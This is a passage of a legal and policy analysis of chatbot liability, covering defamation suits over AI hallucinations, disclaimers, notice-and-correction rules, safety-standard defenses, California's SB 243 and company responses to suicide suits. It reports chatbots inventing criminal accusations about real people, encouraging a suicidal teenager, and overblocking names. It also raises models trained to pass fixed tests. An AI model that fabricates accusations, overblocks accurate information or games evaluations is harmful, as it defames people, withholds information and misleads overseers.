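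Usually no employee sees a chatbot's sentence before the user does. The engineers know that the model sometimes invents things, but not that it is about to accuse a particular person of embezzlement. If the law requires the company to have doubted that specific sentence, a company could hardly ever act with actual malice the first time its model defames someone. Plaintiffs have therefore argued that general knowledge of errors is enough, that the company built its model to defame them, or that it ignored their complaints about earlier output.

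### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The first of these lawsuits to reach a judgment arose from a request that a journalist, Fred Riehl, made to ChatGPT in May 2023. He asked it to summarize a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT displayed a warning that it could not open his link and had no information from the period when the group filed the suit, according to AEI. After several attempts, it produced a summary in which the foundation's founder was suing Mark Walters, a radio host, for embezzling the group's money. The real lawsuit did not involve Walters.

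Riehl sat on the foundation's board and asked the founder about the accusation. Within 90 minutes he knew it was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia that June.

OpenAI asked Judge Tracie Cason to dismiss the case, arguing that there was "no listener who believed the alleged defamatory content." According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules*, the company also accused Riehl of misusing the tool and breaking its terms. Cason denied the motion in January 2024. The Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons, so it settled nothing about when a chatbot's maker is liable, though commentators took the ruling as a warning to the industry.

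Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on May 19, 2025, after discovery. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her reasoning on each ground.

Cason first held that the summary had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" would not have taken it as stating "actual facts" without checking. She relied on OpenAI's general disclaimers, ChatGPT's specific warnings in the conversation, Riehl's earlier experience of "flat-out fictional responses," and the fact that he had not believed the accusation. This is narrower than a rule that disclaimers defeat every claim, because Riehl sat on the board of the organization ChatGPT was describing and few readers are in that position.

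The second ground was negligence. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a product it knew would make false statements. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because developers would be liable for their language models' mistakes no matter how much care they took. She wanted evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and Walters had none. Under her reasoning, a plaintiff could still succeed by identifying a missing precaution, such as a check that stops the model from accusing a named person of a crime without a source.

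Cason also found no actual malice. She held that Walters was a public figure at least on this subject, noting his radio audience, which he put at 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the reply to Riehl would probably be false. She gave weight to OpenAI's warnings and to its expert, who testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading." Walters offered no expert to dispute this.

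OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors helped its defense, but they may not have been necessary. A company that had made no such efforts would also have had no specific knowledge about Walters. The Supreme Court held in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) that deliberately avoiding the truth counts as actual malice, but a plaintiff would have to prove that someone at the company had chosen not to find out.

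The last ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had lost nothing. Georgia law allows punitive damages only if the plaintiff has asked for a retraction, and Walters never asked OpenAI for one. Cason held that he could not get presumed damages either, partly because the accusation involved a matter of public concern and he had not shown actual malice.

### When readers believe the output

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, customers who canceled contracts in late 2024 said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a suit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales. No government had ever sued it. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. Google moved the case to federal court, but a judge there sent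 it back to state court, where no ruling on Google's defenses appears to be public.

As a private plaintiff, Wolf River would normally need to prove only negligence. But in *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star* (1985), Minnesota's Supreme Court held that companies suing the media over matters of legitimate public interest may have to prove actual malice. Google could claim the same protection, but it would have to explain why a search company counts as media.

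Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 after Bing combined information about him with information about a convicted terrorist of nearly the same name (*Battle v. Microsoft*). Microsoft invoked the arbitration clause in its terms, and a federal judge in Maryland sent the case to an arbitrator in October 2024. No outcome appears to be public. The court therefore did not rule on whether a company is liable for merging information about two real people. That kind of error could be easier to test for than a wholly invented accusation.

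Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued two companies. He sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. He and Meta settled that August, before any ruling on Meta's defenses, and Starbuck began advising the company on AI bias.

Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025. He had first complained in December 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard tied him to a white supremacist. In February 2024, a Google employee who had been trying to help told him that she had failed and resigned. He sent two more complaints to Google's legal department in the summer of 2025. Over the next two months, according to his lawsuit, Google's AI products made 22 false statements about him, including that he had shot a man and faced accusations of rape. Google does not contend that any of them was true.

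Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. Adams rejected all three arguments on July 24, 2026. On damages, she held that his fear of being attacked was enough at this stage even if Tennessee law applied. She distinguished *Walters* because Cason had ruled in that case after discovery, while Adams had no evidence of which disclaimers Google had shown to whom. Delaware law also doesn't require a reader to have believed the statement.

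Two of Starbuck's allegations rest on statements Google's AI made about itself. It said that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that he could not call the system a habitual source of falsehoods and also rely on its statements. Adams let both allegations stand because Delaware requires only that a claim be conceivable. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines this "sensational" theory of actual malice. The AI's statements look like weak evidence because a language model does not ordinarily have information about what other users have read or what its designers intended, so both statements may be hallucinations too. Starbuck's earlier complaints are much better evidence because they could show that people at Google knew about the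 problem.

James Keene makes a similar argument about notice in federal court in Illinois. He worked as an FBI informant, and the television series *Black Bird* tells his story. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI Overviews said in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He complained twice that month, and he says Google privately apologized for an "unknown error." But he alleges that an Overview repeated the life-sentence claim in June 2026, and that others later called him a drug and gun dealer. Judge Thomas Durkin, who treats Keene as a public figure on this subject, let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene amended his complaint in October.

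Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X over chatbot summaries that allegedly overstated their sources by reporting that a court had held him responsible for deception. US securities regulators had accused him of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens, but a court found only that he had failed to register the sale, and he settled without admitting fraud. Newspapers face the same kind of claim when they overstate a court document. Grybniak, too, says the errors continued after he reported them.

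### Notice, correction and design

Before courts had ruled on any of these suits, Volokh's *Large Libel Models* argued that a company might meet the actual malice standard if it receives notice of a particular false statement and refuses to act. By then, someone at the company knows that the model is producing the statement and has reason to think it false. In practice, companies would have to set up a system for blocking reported statements, loosely like the one that US copyright law encourages for infringing material.

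Volokh would also let private plaintiffs bring negligence claims over how a company designed its model. The media law scholar Nina Brown goes further in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), arguing that product liability fits chatbots better than defamation law does. A court would then examine the design and the warnings, and would not need to find a person who knew that a sentence was false. In *Walters*, a New York University law clinic urged Cason to consider whether an alternative design would have prevented the accusation, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025).

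Product liability would avoid the problem of the missing author, but it mainly compensates physical injury and property damage, while defamation harms a reputation. If the false sentence is the defect, a company can cite *Winter*, the mushroom encyclopedia case, to argue that product liability doesn't cover it. The Supreme Court would also be unlikely to let public figures escape the actual malice rule by relabeling their claims. It refused to let the minister Jerry Falwell do so in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), when he sued for emotional distress over a parody.

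In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh accepts that any liability will bring more lawsuits, including bad ones. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* proposes narrower liability. A company would be liable only for accusations that its model invented without being asked to, and only after someone had sent the company the exact prompt and output. That would protect companies from users who ask for a fake scandal and then complain about it, but victims often hear of a false answer from a customer or colleague who didn't save the conversation.

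The institute's condition also assumes that an error stays the same. Starbuck lists 22 statements over about nine weeks, involving different crimes and accusers. If each new accusation required a new notice, Google could correct every statement he reported and still keep defaming him. But a rule that treated one notice as covering everything false about a person would be too strict, since a complaint about an invented conviction does little to help a company anticipate a later error about his military record. Courts could instead ask whether the company took reasonable steps to prevent similar accusations after the first complaint. Adams did not have to choose between these rules, because Starbuck might have identified all 22 statements in his letters.

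### Disclaimers on products sold as reliable

OpenAI argued in *Walters* that, given its warnings, no reasonable person would read the output as fact. AEI noted that this would in effect require users to treat the output as fiction. The argument was easier to make about ChatGPT in 2023, when it could not search the web and gave Riehl a response to that effect. Chatbots can now search for current information and link to their sources, which can undercut an accuracy disclaimer by suggesting that the output has been checked.

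In January 2026, Google told Durkin that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers, according to Mealey's (2026). But after Google lost the Munich case over summaries that linked two publishers to scams, a spokesperson said that the company invests heavily to ensure that "the vast majority" of Overviews are accurate. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that the Munich judges rejected Google's argument that people know not to trust AI blindly, because nothing in the summary indicated it might be unreliable. Google said it would appeal. A similar result had appeared even after the publishers sent Google a formal legal warning, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

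The contrast between warnings and advertising is sharper for specialized products. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) cites a Stanford study in which legal research tools gave false answers almost 20% of the time. LexisNexis had advertised one of those tools as delivering "hallucination-free" linked citations. A lawyer who read the advertisement could reasonably believe an answer despite a warning elsewhere on the site.

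Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* that a chatbot's disclaimers can't work as waivers, because the person the chatbot accuses never agreed to them. Defamation law also applies to statements that a reader knows may be wrong. A newspaper that printed "we sometimes make mistakes" on every page would still be liable for falsely reporting a conviction.

Volokh considers what he calls the "first stab" theory perhaps the strongest argument for immunity. In this theory, a chatbot's answer is a useful starting point that users should verify before acting on it. Some users do, as Riehl did. In a test that The Volokh Conspiracy describes, ChatGPT accused a law professor of plagiarism, then apologized and withdrew the claim when Volokh asked for details. Volokh thinks a user who saw both answers would not have received a defamatory message, but many reasonable users would stop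 after the first. For example, an employer with 100 applicants may reject the one a chatbot calls a thief without checking.

Disclaimers may also become less effective as models improve. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers about people and 20% are false. Most users have learned to check, so only one in ten of the false answers, or 20, misleads someone. If the error rate falls to 2%, users may stop checking, even though the disclaimer hasn't changed. If eight in ten false answers now mislead someone, that is 16 of the 20. A tenfold drop in the error rate has reduced the number of misleading answers by only a fifth.

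A warning can help either side in a defamation case. Walters quoted Altman as saying that he trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth," according to The Volokh Conspiracy. Walters used this as evidence that OpenAI was reckless, but it also supports OpenAI's claim that it was open about the product's limits. A warning attached to a particular answer, such as a note that the model found no source for an accusation, would be much more informative than a general disclaimer. If courts gave credit only for such specific warnings, companies would have a reason to build models that can detect when their answers are guesses.

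### What each defense rewards

Suppose the hypothetical company's chatbot falsely accuses 1,000 people a year, and each loses $20,000, half before complaining and half after. The company could spend $4 million on accuracy work that prevents half of the accusations, or $1 million on a system that prevents the later losses by correcting errors once someone reports them. Assume for now that everyone finds out and complains.

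| The company escapes liability by | Its cheapest choice | Its yearly cost | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it pays for all harm) | Accuracy work and corrections | $5 million + $5 million in damages | $5 million |
| Posting a disclaimer | Disclaimer only | Almost nothing | $20 million |
| Making reasonable efforts at accuracy | Accuracy work only | $4 million | $10 million |
| Correcting errors after a complaint | Corrections only | $1 million | $10 million |

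If a disclaimer always worked, the company would owe the same amount however often its chatbot was wrong. The defense may still be expensive, though. Adams and Durkin both declined to decide at the start which warnings users had seen, so Google could not use its disclaimers to avoid discovery.

The reasonable efforts defense rewards prevention only if courts test what the company did. Cason accepted the expert's account of OpenAI's work because Walters offered nothing to rebut it. Goldman points out that OpenAI largely sets its own industry's standard. A better-prepared plaintiff could compare the model's error rate with those of rivals, or show that a cheap filter would have caught the accusation.

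A rule based on notice doesn't reward the company for preventing the first false statement. It also depends on victims finding out about the statements. If only one in ten did, ignoring complaints would cost the company $1 million a year, the same as the correction system. With fewer complaints, the system would cost more than it saved. The company would also gain by making complaints hard to submit. Adams reduced that incentive slightly when she refused to assume that notice to Google's lawyers didn't count. If only notice to the responsible engineers mattered, a company could keep complaints from reaching them.

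If the law required both reasonable accuracy work and prompt correction, the company would do both, spending $5 million and leaving $5 million of harm. American law could come close to this by letting private people sue over careless design and public figures sue over ignored complaints. A disclaimer that defeated both kinds of claim would remove the incentives to improve accuracy and correct errors.

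The other grounds in *Walters* weaken safety incentives less. Rejecting a claim because the only reader knew the statement was false, or because the plaintiff lost nothing, excludes cases with little harm to prevent. Georgia's rule on retraction requests gives a company a chance to fix an error before it faces punitive damages. If the court had rejected Walters's claim only on those grounds, OpenAI would still have had good reason to worry about a plaintiff like Wolf River, whose customers believed what they read.

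Measures to prevent defamation can also block accurate information. In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT was cutting off any reply that contained certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped expose the scheme. Blocking his name prevented the false accusation, but it also kept users from learning what he had done and affected anyone else called Brian Hood. A company that is liable for defamation but not for withholding information will find blocking attractive, since it costs less than training a model to give accurate answers.

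## Defenses earned by meeting a safety standard

OpenAI defeated the negligence claim in *Walters* partly because nobody disputed its expert's view that its work on errors was "industry-leading." Companies sued over suicides and killings can similarly argue that they did what their competitors did, used the safest design feasible at the time, or obeyed the safety rules. These defenses are care-dependent, so a company has to do something to earn them. How much they encourage safety depends on how demanding the standard is and whether meeting it ends the case or only helps the company's argument.

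### Custom and the tugs without radios

The leading case on custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio bulletins had forecast the storm, and other tugs that received them took shelter. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and the sets their masters had brought aboard did not work. The owner's defense was that tug companies generally did not supply radios.

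Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, noting that an adequate receiver was cheap. He wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices, and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

Courts still accept custom as evidence of reasonable care, because it shows what companies have found practical and lets jurors see that they may be condemning an entire industry, but the jury can reject it. In the Oxford study of gradual distress, most of the chatbot models seldom replied adequately. If custom were conclusive, a company whose model did that badly could claim it had been careful. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury could also consider that the best model usually succeeded, and ask how burdensome it would have been for the others to do as well.

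Plaintiffs can also cite industry custom. If other developers spend months on safety testing, the Raines' allegation that OpenAI compressed its planned testing into a week becomes more damaging.

A conclusive custom defense would discourage companies from being the first to adopt a safeguard. Suppose the hypothetical company from the first section has four identical rivals, and none of the five has the $10 million safeguard. All five are following industry custom, so they owe nothing. The first to adopt the safeguard spends $10 million, saves nothing in liability, and begins to create a custom that plaintiffs could later use against the others. Courts have traditionally let doctors rely on their profession's accepted practice, but doctors have licensing boards and duties to individual patients, which chatbot makers lack.

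### The safest design available at the time

A company can also argue that no safer design was feasible when it released its product. Under one of California's two tests for design defects, jurors weigh a design's risks against its benefits, and they consider whether a safer alternative was feasible, what it would have cost and what users would have lost with it. The argument helps less under the other test, which is based on consumer expectations. A Florida statute requires jurors in design cases to consider the technical knowledge that existed when the company made the product, not when the injury occurred.

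With chatbots, it is hard to settle on the date at which courts should judge whether a safer design was feasible. A carmaker can't easily refit cars it has already sold, but OpenAI could have changed GPT-4o or its safeguards on any day between the model's release in May 2024 and Adam Raine's death 11 months later. If courts judge feasibility at the time of the conversation, companies have a reason to add safeguards as they become available. If courts look only at the launch, a company could keep an outdated model in service and still have a good defense to a design claim.

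The Raines cite ChatGPT's refusals to reproduce copyrighted books as proof that OpenAI could have made it end conversations about suicide. OpenAI could reply that a request for a novel's text is easier to recognize than a suicidal user who says he is writing fiction, and that ending a conversation may leave someone in danger with nobody to talk to.

Unlike a rule that treats industry custom as conclusive, this defense can push a whole industry to improve safety. Once one company builds a better crisis system, plaintiffs can use it as evidence against every competitor that lacks one.

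### What a chatbot standard would contain

In a tort case, a company that broke a safety rule meant to prevent the plaintiff's injury usually faces at least a presumption of negligence, but obeying the rule is normally only evidence of care, because courts treat most regulations as minimums. Some states, including Florida and Texas, give compliance more weight. They presume that a product is not defective if it met certain government safety standards, although the plaintiff can rebut the presumption.

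There is little agreement on what safety standard chatbots should meet. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, would direct courts to consider human control mechanisms, safety and security protocols, and rigorous testing before release, but it leaves most of the details open. For users at risk of suicide, a rule could require a document, such as a published plan for handling crises; a feature, such as a message with a hotline number; or a result, such as adequate replies in 80% of test conversations.

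It matters a great deal whether a safety standard requires a mention of support or an adequate response. In the Oxford study, GPT-5.5 usually suggested some kind of support when signs of distress were spread out, but it seldom met the support workers' minimum. It would do fairly well under the first standard and fail badly under the second.

Rules based on results need reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to a proposed federal framework for frontier AI because the framework's main requirements, including third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks, depend on methods that don't exist yet. Tests of how chatbots handle distress are further along, as the Oxford study shows, but a fixed public test would let companies train their models to pass it without improving how they handle other conversations. To prevent this, a regulator would have to keep some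 of the test conversations secret and replace them regularly.

### California's SB 243

California has already adopted a standard, which mostly requires companies to produce documents and build certain features. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, covers "companion chatbots," meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. This definition could include ChatGPT, though the law excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service.

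An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of it. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Because the duties toward minors apply only when the operator knows a user's age, they give companies a reason not to find it out.

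Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Compliance does not shield a company from other claims, because the law's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws. A family could lose under SB 243 because the company had a protocol, but still win a negligence case because the protocol was poor. The company could cite its compliance as evidence of care, and the jury would decide how much weight to give it.

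Lawmakers weakened the bill's checks on compliance before passing it. An earlier version required regular independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some support as a result, according to a later analysis for the Legislature.

The earlier version also required operators to report how often a chatbot brought up suicide with a user. The final law requires them to report only their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they issue, starting in July 2027. If the law had applied to Adam's conversations, OpenAI would have had to report the referrals it cites, but not ChatGPT's far more numerous mentions of suicide. A high number of referrals could mean that a safeguard works, or that many users are in distress and the chatbot keeps talking to them.

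### Bills that would change what compliance is worth

Legislators have proposed different rewards for companies that meet a standard. U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis's *RISE Act of 2025* would give AI developers immunity for some errors. The Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would limit liability for catastrophes. The *AI LEAD Act*, from U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would make compliance relevant but not decisive. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy are drafting the SAFE AI Act, which would combine federal standards with a new liability rule.

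| Proposal | Condition | Protection from liability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Publish a model card and the model's guiding instructions, explain its limits to professionals, and keep these up to date | Immunity for errors when a licensed professional uses the AI for a client, unless the developer was reckless or worse | In the Senate Commerce Committee as of June 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish and follow a safety protocol, and publish a transparency report | No liability for defined catastrophes, unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly | Returned to the state Senate's Assignments Committee in May 2026 |
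| AI LEAD Act | Comply with any applicable safety statute or regulation | None guaranteed, but a court may consider compliance | In the Senate Judiciary Committee as of June 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Meet safety standards set by the government | None reported | Discussion draft as of December 2026 |

PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* and *AI LEAD Act* track the two Senate bills, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) tracks the state bill. All three bills will lapse in January 2027 unless legislators pass them first.

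The RISE Act would apply if, for example, a doctor relied on a chatbot's mistaken dose. It would not help OpenAI in *Raine*, because Adam was not a professional's client. Sen. Lummis argues that the Act does not grant blanket immunity, because developers must disclose how their models work and professionals remain responsible for their advice (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). Leaving responsibility with professionals makes some economic sense, because a doctor can check a dose and choose a more reliable product, and the threat of a malpractice suit gives the doctor a reason to do both.

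But the bill sets no minimum level of accuracy. A developer could report a high error rate in its model card and keep its immunity, as long as its conduct wasn't reckless. If the doctor had also taken reasonable care, the injured patient would have nobody to sue. The developer must update its documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new type of failure, and it can lose immunity for harm that a missed update causes. This duty is useful, but a developer can reduce the number of updates it has to make by not looking for failures.

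Illinois SB 3444 covers harms in which at least 100 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage reaches $1 billion. The harm must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or an AI acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. None of the current chatbot suits appears to involve harm on that scale, but the bill is relevant here because it would give companies a defense for meeting a safety standard.

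To earn the protection, a developer writes its own safety protocol, follows it, and publishes a high-level summary of items such as its tests and risk thresholds. It can redact trade secrets. A company that promised monthly tests by outside experts could lose its immunity by missing one, but it would almost certainly comply if it had promised only "appropriate" tests. A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models, but the bill doesn't require the models to pass.

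*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) cites Wired's report that OpenAI supports SB 3444. A company spokesperson said the bill's approach reduces serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Fortune (2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor who studies AI liability, told the magazine that the bill offers "near total protection" in exchange for "a very weak requirement."

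The AI LEAD Act largely follows the Restatement's approach to compliance. A product that broke a safety rule would be defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses, but a court could still find a defect in one that complied. For a negligent design claim, plaintiffs would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. The bill would also hold a developer strictly liable for a product that is defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer "exercised all possible care." The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says the bill would apply to new suits over injuries that happened before it became law, which the firm considers potentially unfair.

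The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That wording fits an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer better than a chatbot that encourages its own user's suicide. Hashim and his colleagues report no exemption for developers that meet the federal standards, most of which would take effect after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties for violations and calls the bill a "floor" that states could exceed. If the final bill lets people sue a company that met every standard, the company will still have a reason to do more than the standards require.

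### When a floor becomes a ceiling

Suppose regulators require the hypothetical company to adopt its $10 million safeguard, which cuts the number of injuries from 20 a year to eight. The company then discovers that spending another $2 million to improve its model's replies in long conversations would prevent four more injuries, which would cause $20 million in harm. Assume again that every injury leads to a claim.

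| Legal effect of the standard | Company's cheapest choice | Its yearly cost | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance is no defense | Exceed the standard | $12 million + $20 million = $32 million | $20 million |
| Compliance wins half of the cases | Exceed the standard | $12 million + $10 million = $22 million | $20 million |
| Compliance gives immunity | Meet the standard and stop | $10 million | $40 million |
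| Publishing a protocol for $100,000 gives immunity | Publish and stop | $100,000 | $100 million |

With immunity, the company would lose $2 million by preventing $20 million of harm. It would also have a reason to hide its discovery, because regulators might require the improvement. A company ahead of its rivals might still want a stricter rule, because the rule would cost its rivals more.

Treating compliance as evidence avoids most of this problem. The company would still gain from doing the extra $2 million of work unless compliant companies won more than 90% of cases. The immunity in the third row is still far better than no liability and no standard, which would leave $100 million of harm. A regulator that learned of the improvement and updated its rule could also reduce the remaining harm to $20 million. Immunity is therefore easier to justify when the government checks products closely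 and revises its requirements often.

American law already gives makers of medical devices more protection from lawsuits when the government has reviewed their device more thoroughly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full federal approval of a device before sale blocks most state-law claims about its safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused similar protection to a device that went through a shorter review, meant to establish that a product resembled one already on sale. The full review took about 1,200 hours on average and the shorter one about 20. A safety protocol that a company writes itself, like the one in SB 3444, would involve even less outside scrutiny than the shorter review.

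Who pays for an audit also matters. Hashim and his colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where companies normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. AI safety is harder to measure than pollution, so an auditor who wants to please the company has more room to interpret the evidence in its favor.

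### Certainty or a jury

Companies reasonably object to leaving everything to juries. One jury might find a chatbot maker careless for continuing to talk to a suicidal user, and another for cutting one off, and the company still wouldn't know what to do about the next user. A written standard, drafted with advice from clinicians, could settle the question in advance for every company. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that legal uncertainty can lead some companies to take too many precautions, because each extra one improves their chances in court, and others to take too few, because they may escape liability anyway. An overcautious chatbot maker, for example, could have its chatbot refuse to discuss depression.

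Critics reply that companies have too much influence over the standards. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to have the government set binding standards for advanced AI and require independent audits. A month later, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticized a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. He argued that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill in Congress and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A company that helps write a rule may contribute expertise, but it could also favor requirements it knows it already meets.

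Supporters of lawsuits also argue that the threat of being sued makes companies safer. Durbin makes this case for the AI LEAD Act in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Sen. Hawley's office. Juries also have an advantage over regulators because they see internal records about a particular product and a particular death, whereas a regulator usually writes one rule for a whole industry. The same rule might be adequate for a coding assistant and far too weak for a companion app popular with lonely teenagers. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that this is a reason to use both regulation and liability. Regulation sets a minimum for companies that lawsuits would not deter, and liability gives the riskier companies a reason to exceed it.

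Under Texas law, a company that met a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question is presumed not liable, which gives it some of the certainty it wants. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the company withheld relevant information from regulators while they were deciding what to require. Applied to chatbots, the second exception would make it risky for a company to keep quiet about a weakness it had found in long conversations.

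## What companies do when liability rises or falls

In theory, a company adds safeguards when it expects to pay for injuries and skips some of them when a defense protects it. This is hard to test on chatbots because the suits are recent and courts have not issued final rulings on most of the defenses. Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products after families sued, but regulators and reporters were also pressing them. Researchers have better evidence from aviation and medicine, where liability changed sharply and they could measure what followed.

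### Character.AI restricts minors

Character.AI announced new safety measures on the day Garcia sued in October 2024, including a pop-up directing some users to a suicide hotline and changes to the model for users under 18. The company could hardly have built these in a day, so it probably began the work before the suit, though it may have expected one. That December, in the week that A.F. and another mother sued in Texas, it announced a separate model for minors and promised parental controls.

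The biggest change came on October 29, 2025, when Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by November 25 and limit those chats to two hours a day until then (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It also introduced age checks. The company attributed the decision partly to questions from regulators. Futurism noted that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research, and that the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, declined to discuss the suits with The New York Times. This silence is weak evidence about the company's motives, because plaintiffs could have quoted any statement that linked the change to the suits.

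The ban was a serious restriction, but it may not have cost the company much, because the company said fewer than 10% of its users reported being minors. It left the product largely unchanged for everyone else. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but told Nolan that features that foster emotional dependence remained, including for adults. She also worried about teenagers who suddenly lost a chatbot they depended on.

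### OpenAI adds controls and withdraws GPT-4o

OpenAI promised parental controls on August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, and released them on September 29. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off its memory. If OpenAI's systems detect possible self-harm, a small team reviews the conversation and may alert the parents. In *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the announcement on its Indonesian site, OpenAI said it wanted to help families guide teenagers' use and had consulted experts, advocacy groups and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general had unusual leverage because OpenAI was seeking their consent to restructure as a more conventional company. Earlier in September, they had written to OpenAI about the deaths.

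OpenAI's conduct is a partial counterexample to the worry that liability discourages monitoring. The company was already facing a suit based on its own moderation records, and it responded by having people review more conversations. In July 2026 it also began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity.

OpenAI then added age prediction to ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the times of day the person is active. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage restrictions, and an adult can remove them by submitting a selfie to an identity-checking service. OpenAI said it wanted to protect teenagers and "treat adults like adults." The company was also planning a version of ChatGPT for adults, so it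 had a commercial reason to learn users' ages whether or not anyone sued.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o, the model at issue in the first eight San Francisco suits, available for longer than a simple account of deterrence would predict. It removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but brought it back after some paying customers complained that they missed its warmth. OpenAI did not withdraw it again until February 13, 2026, more than five months after the Raines sued.

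When OpenAI (2026) announced that it was withdrawing GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered what people had liked about it. It did not mention the suits. But *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, reports that officials said in internal meetings that the company had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. The two explanations are compatible. As customers moved to newer models, OpenAI had less to lose by withdrawing GPT-4o, so a risk it had tolerated in August may no longer have been worth taking. Outside developers could still use the model in their own products, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

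### Why the effect of the suits is hard to isolate

Nearly every change coincided with several other pressures.

| Change | Lawsuits | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's first measures, October 2024 | Garcia sued the same day | Press coverage of her son's death |
| Character.AI's model for minors, December 2024 | Two Texas families sued that week | The Texas attorney general opened an investigation |
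| OpenAI's parental controls, September 2025 | The Raines had sued in August | State attorneys general, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry and a Senate hearing |
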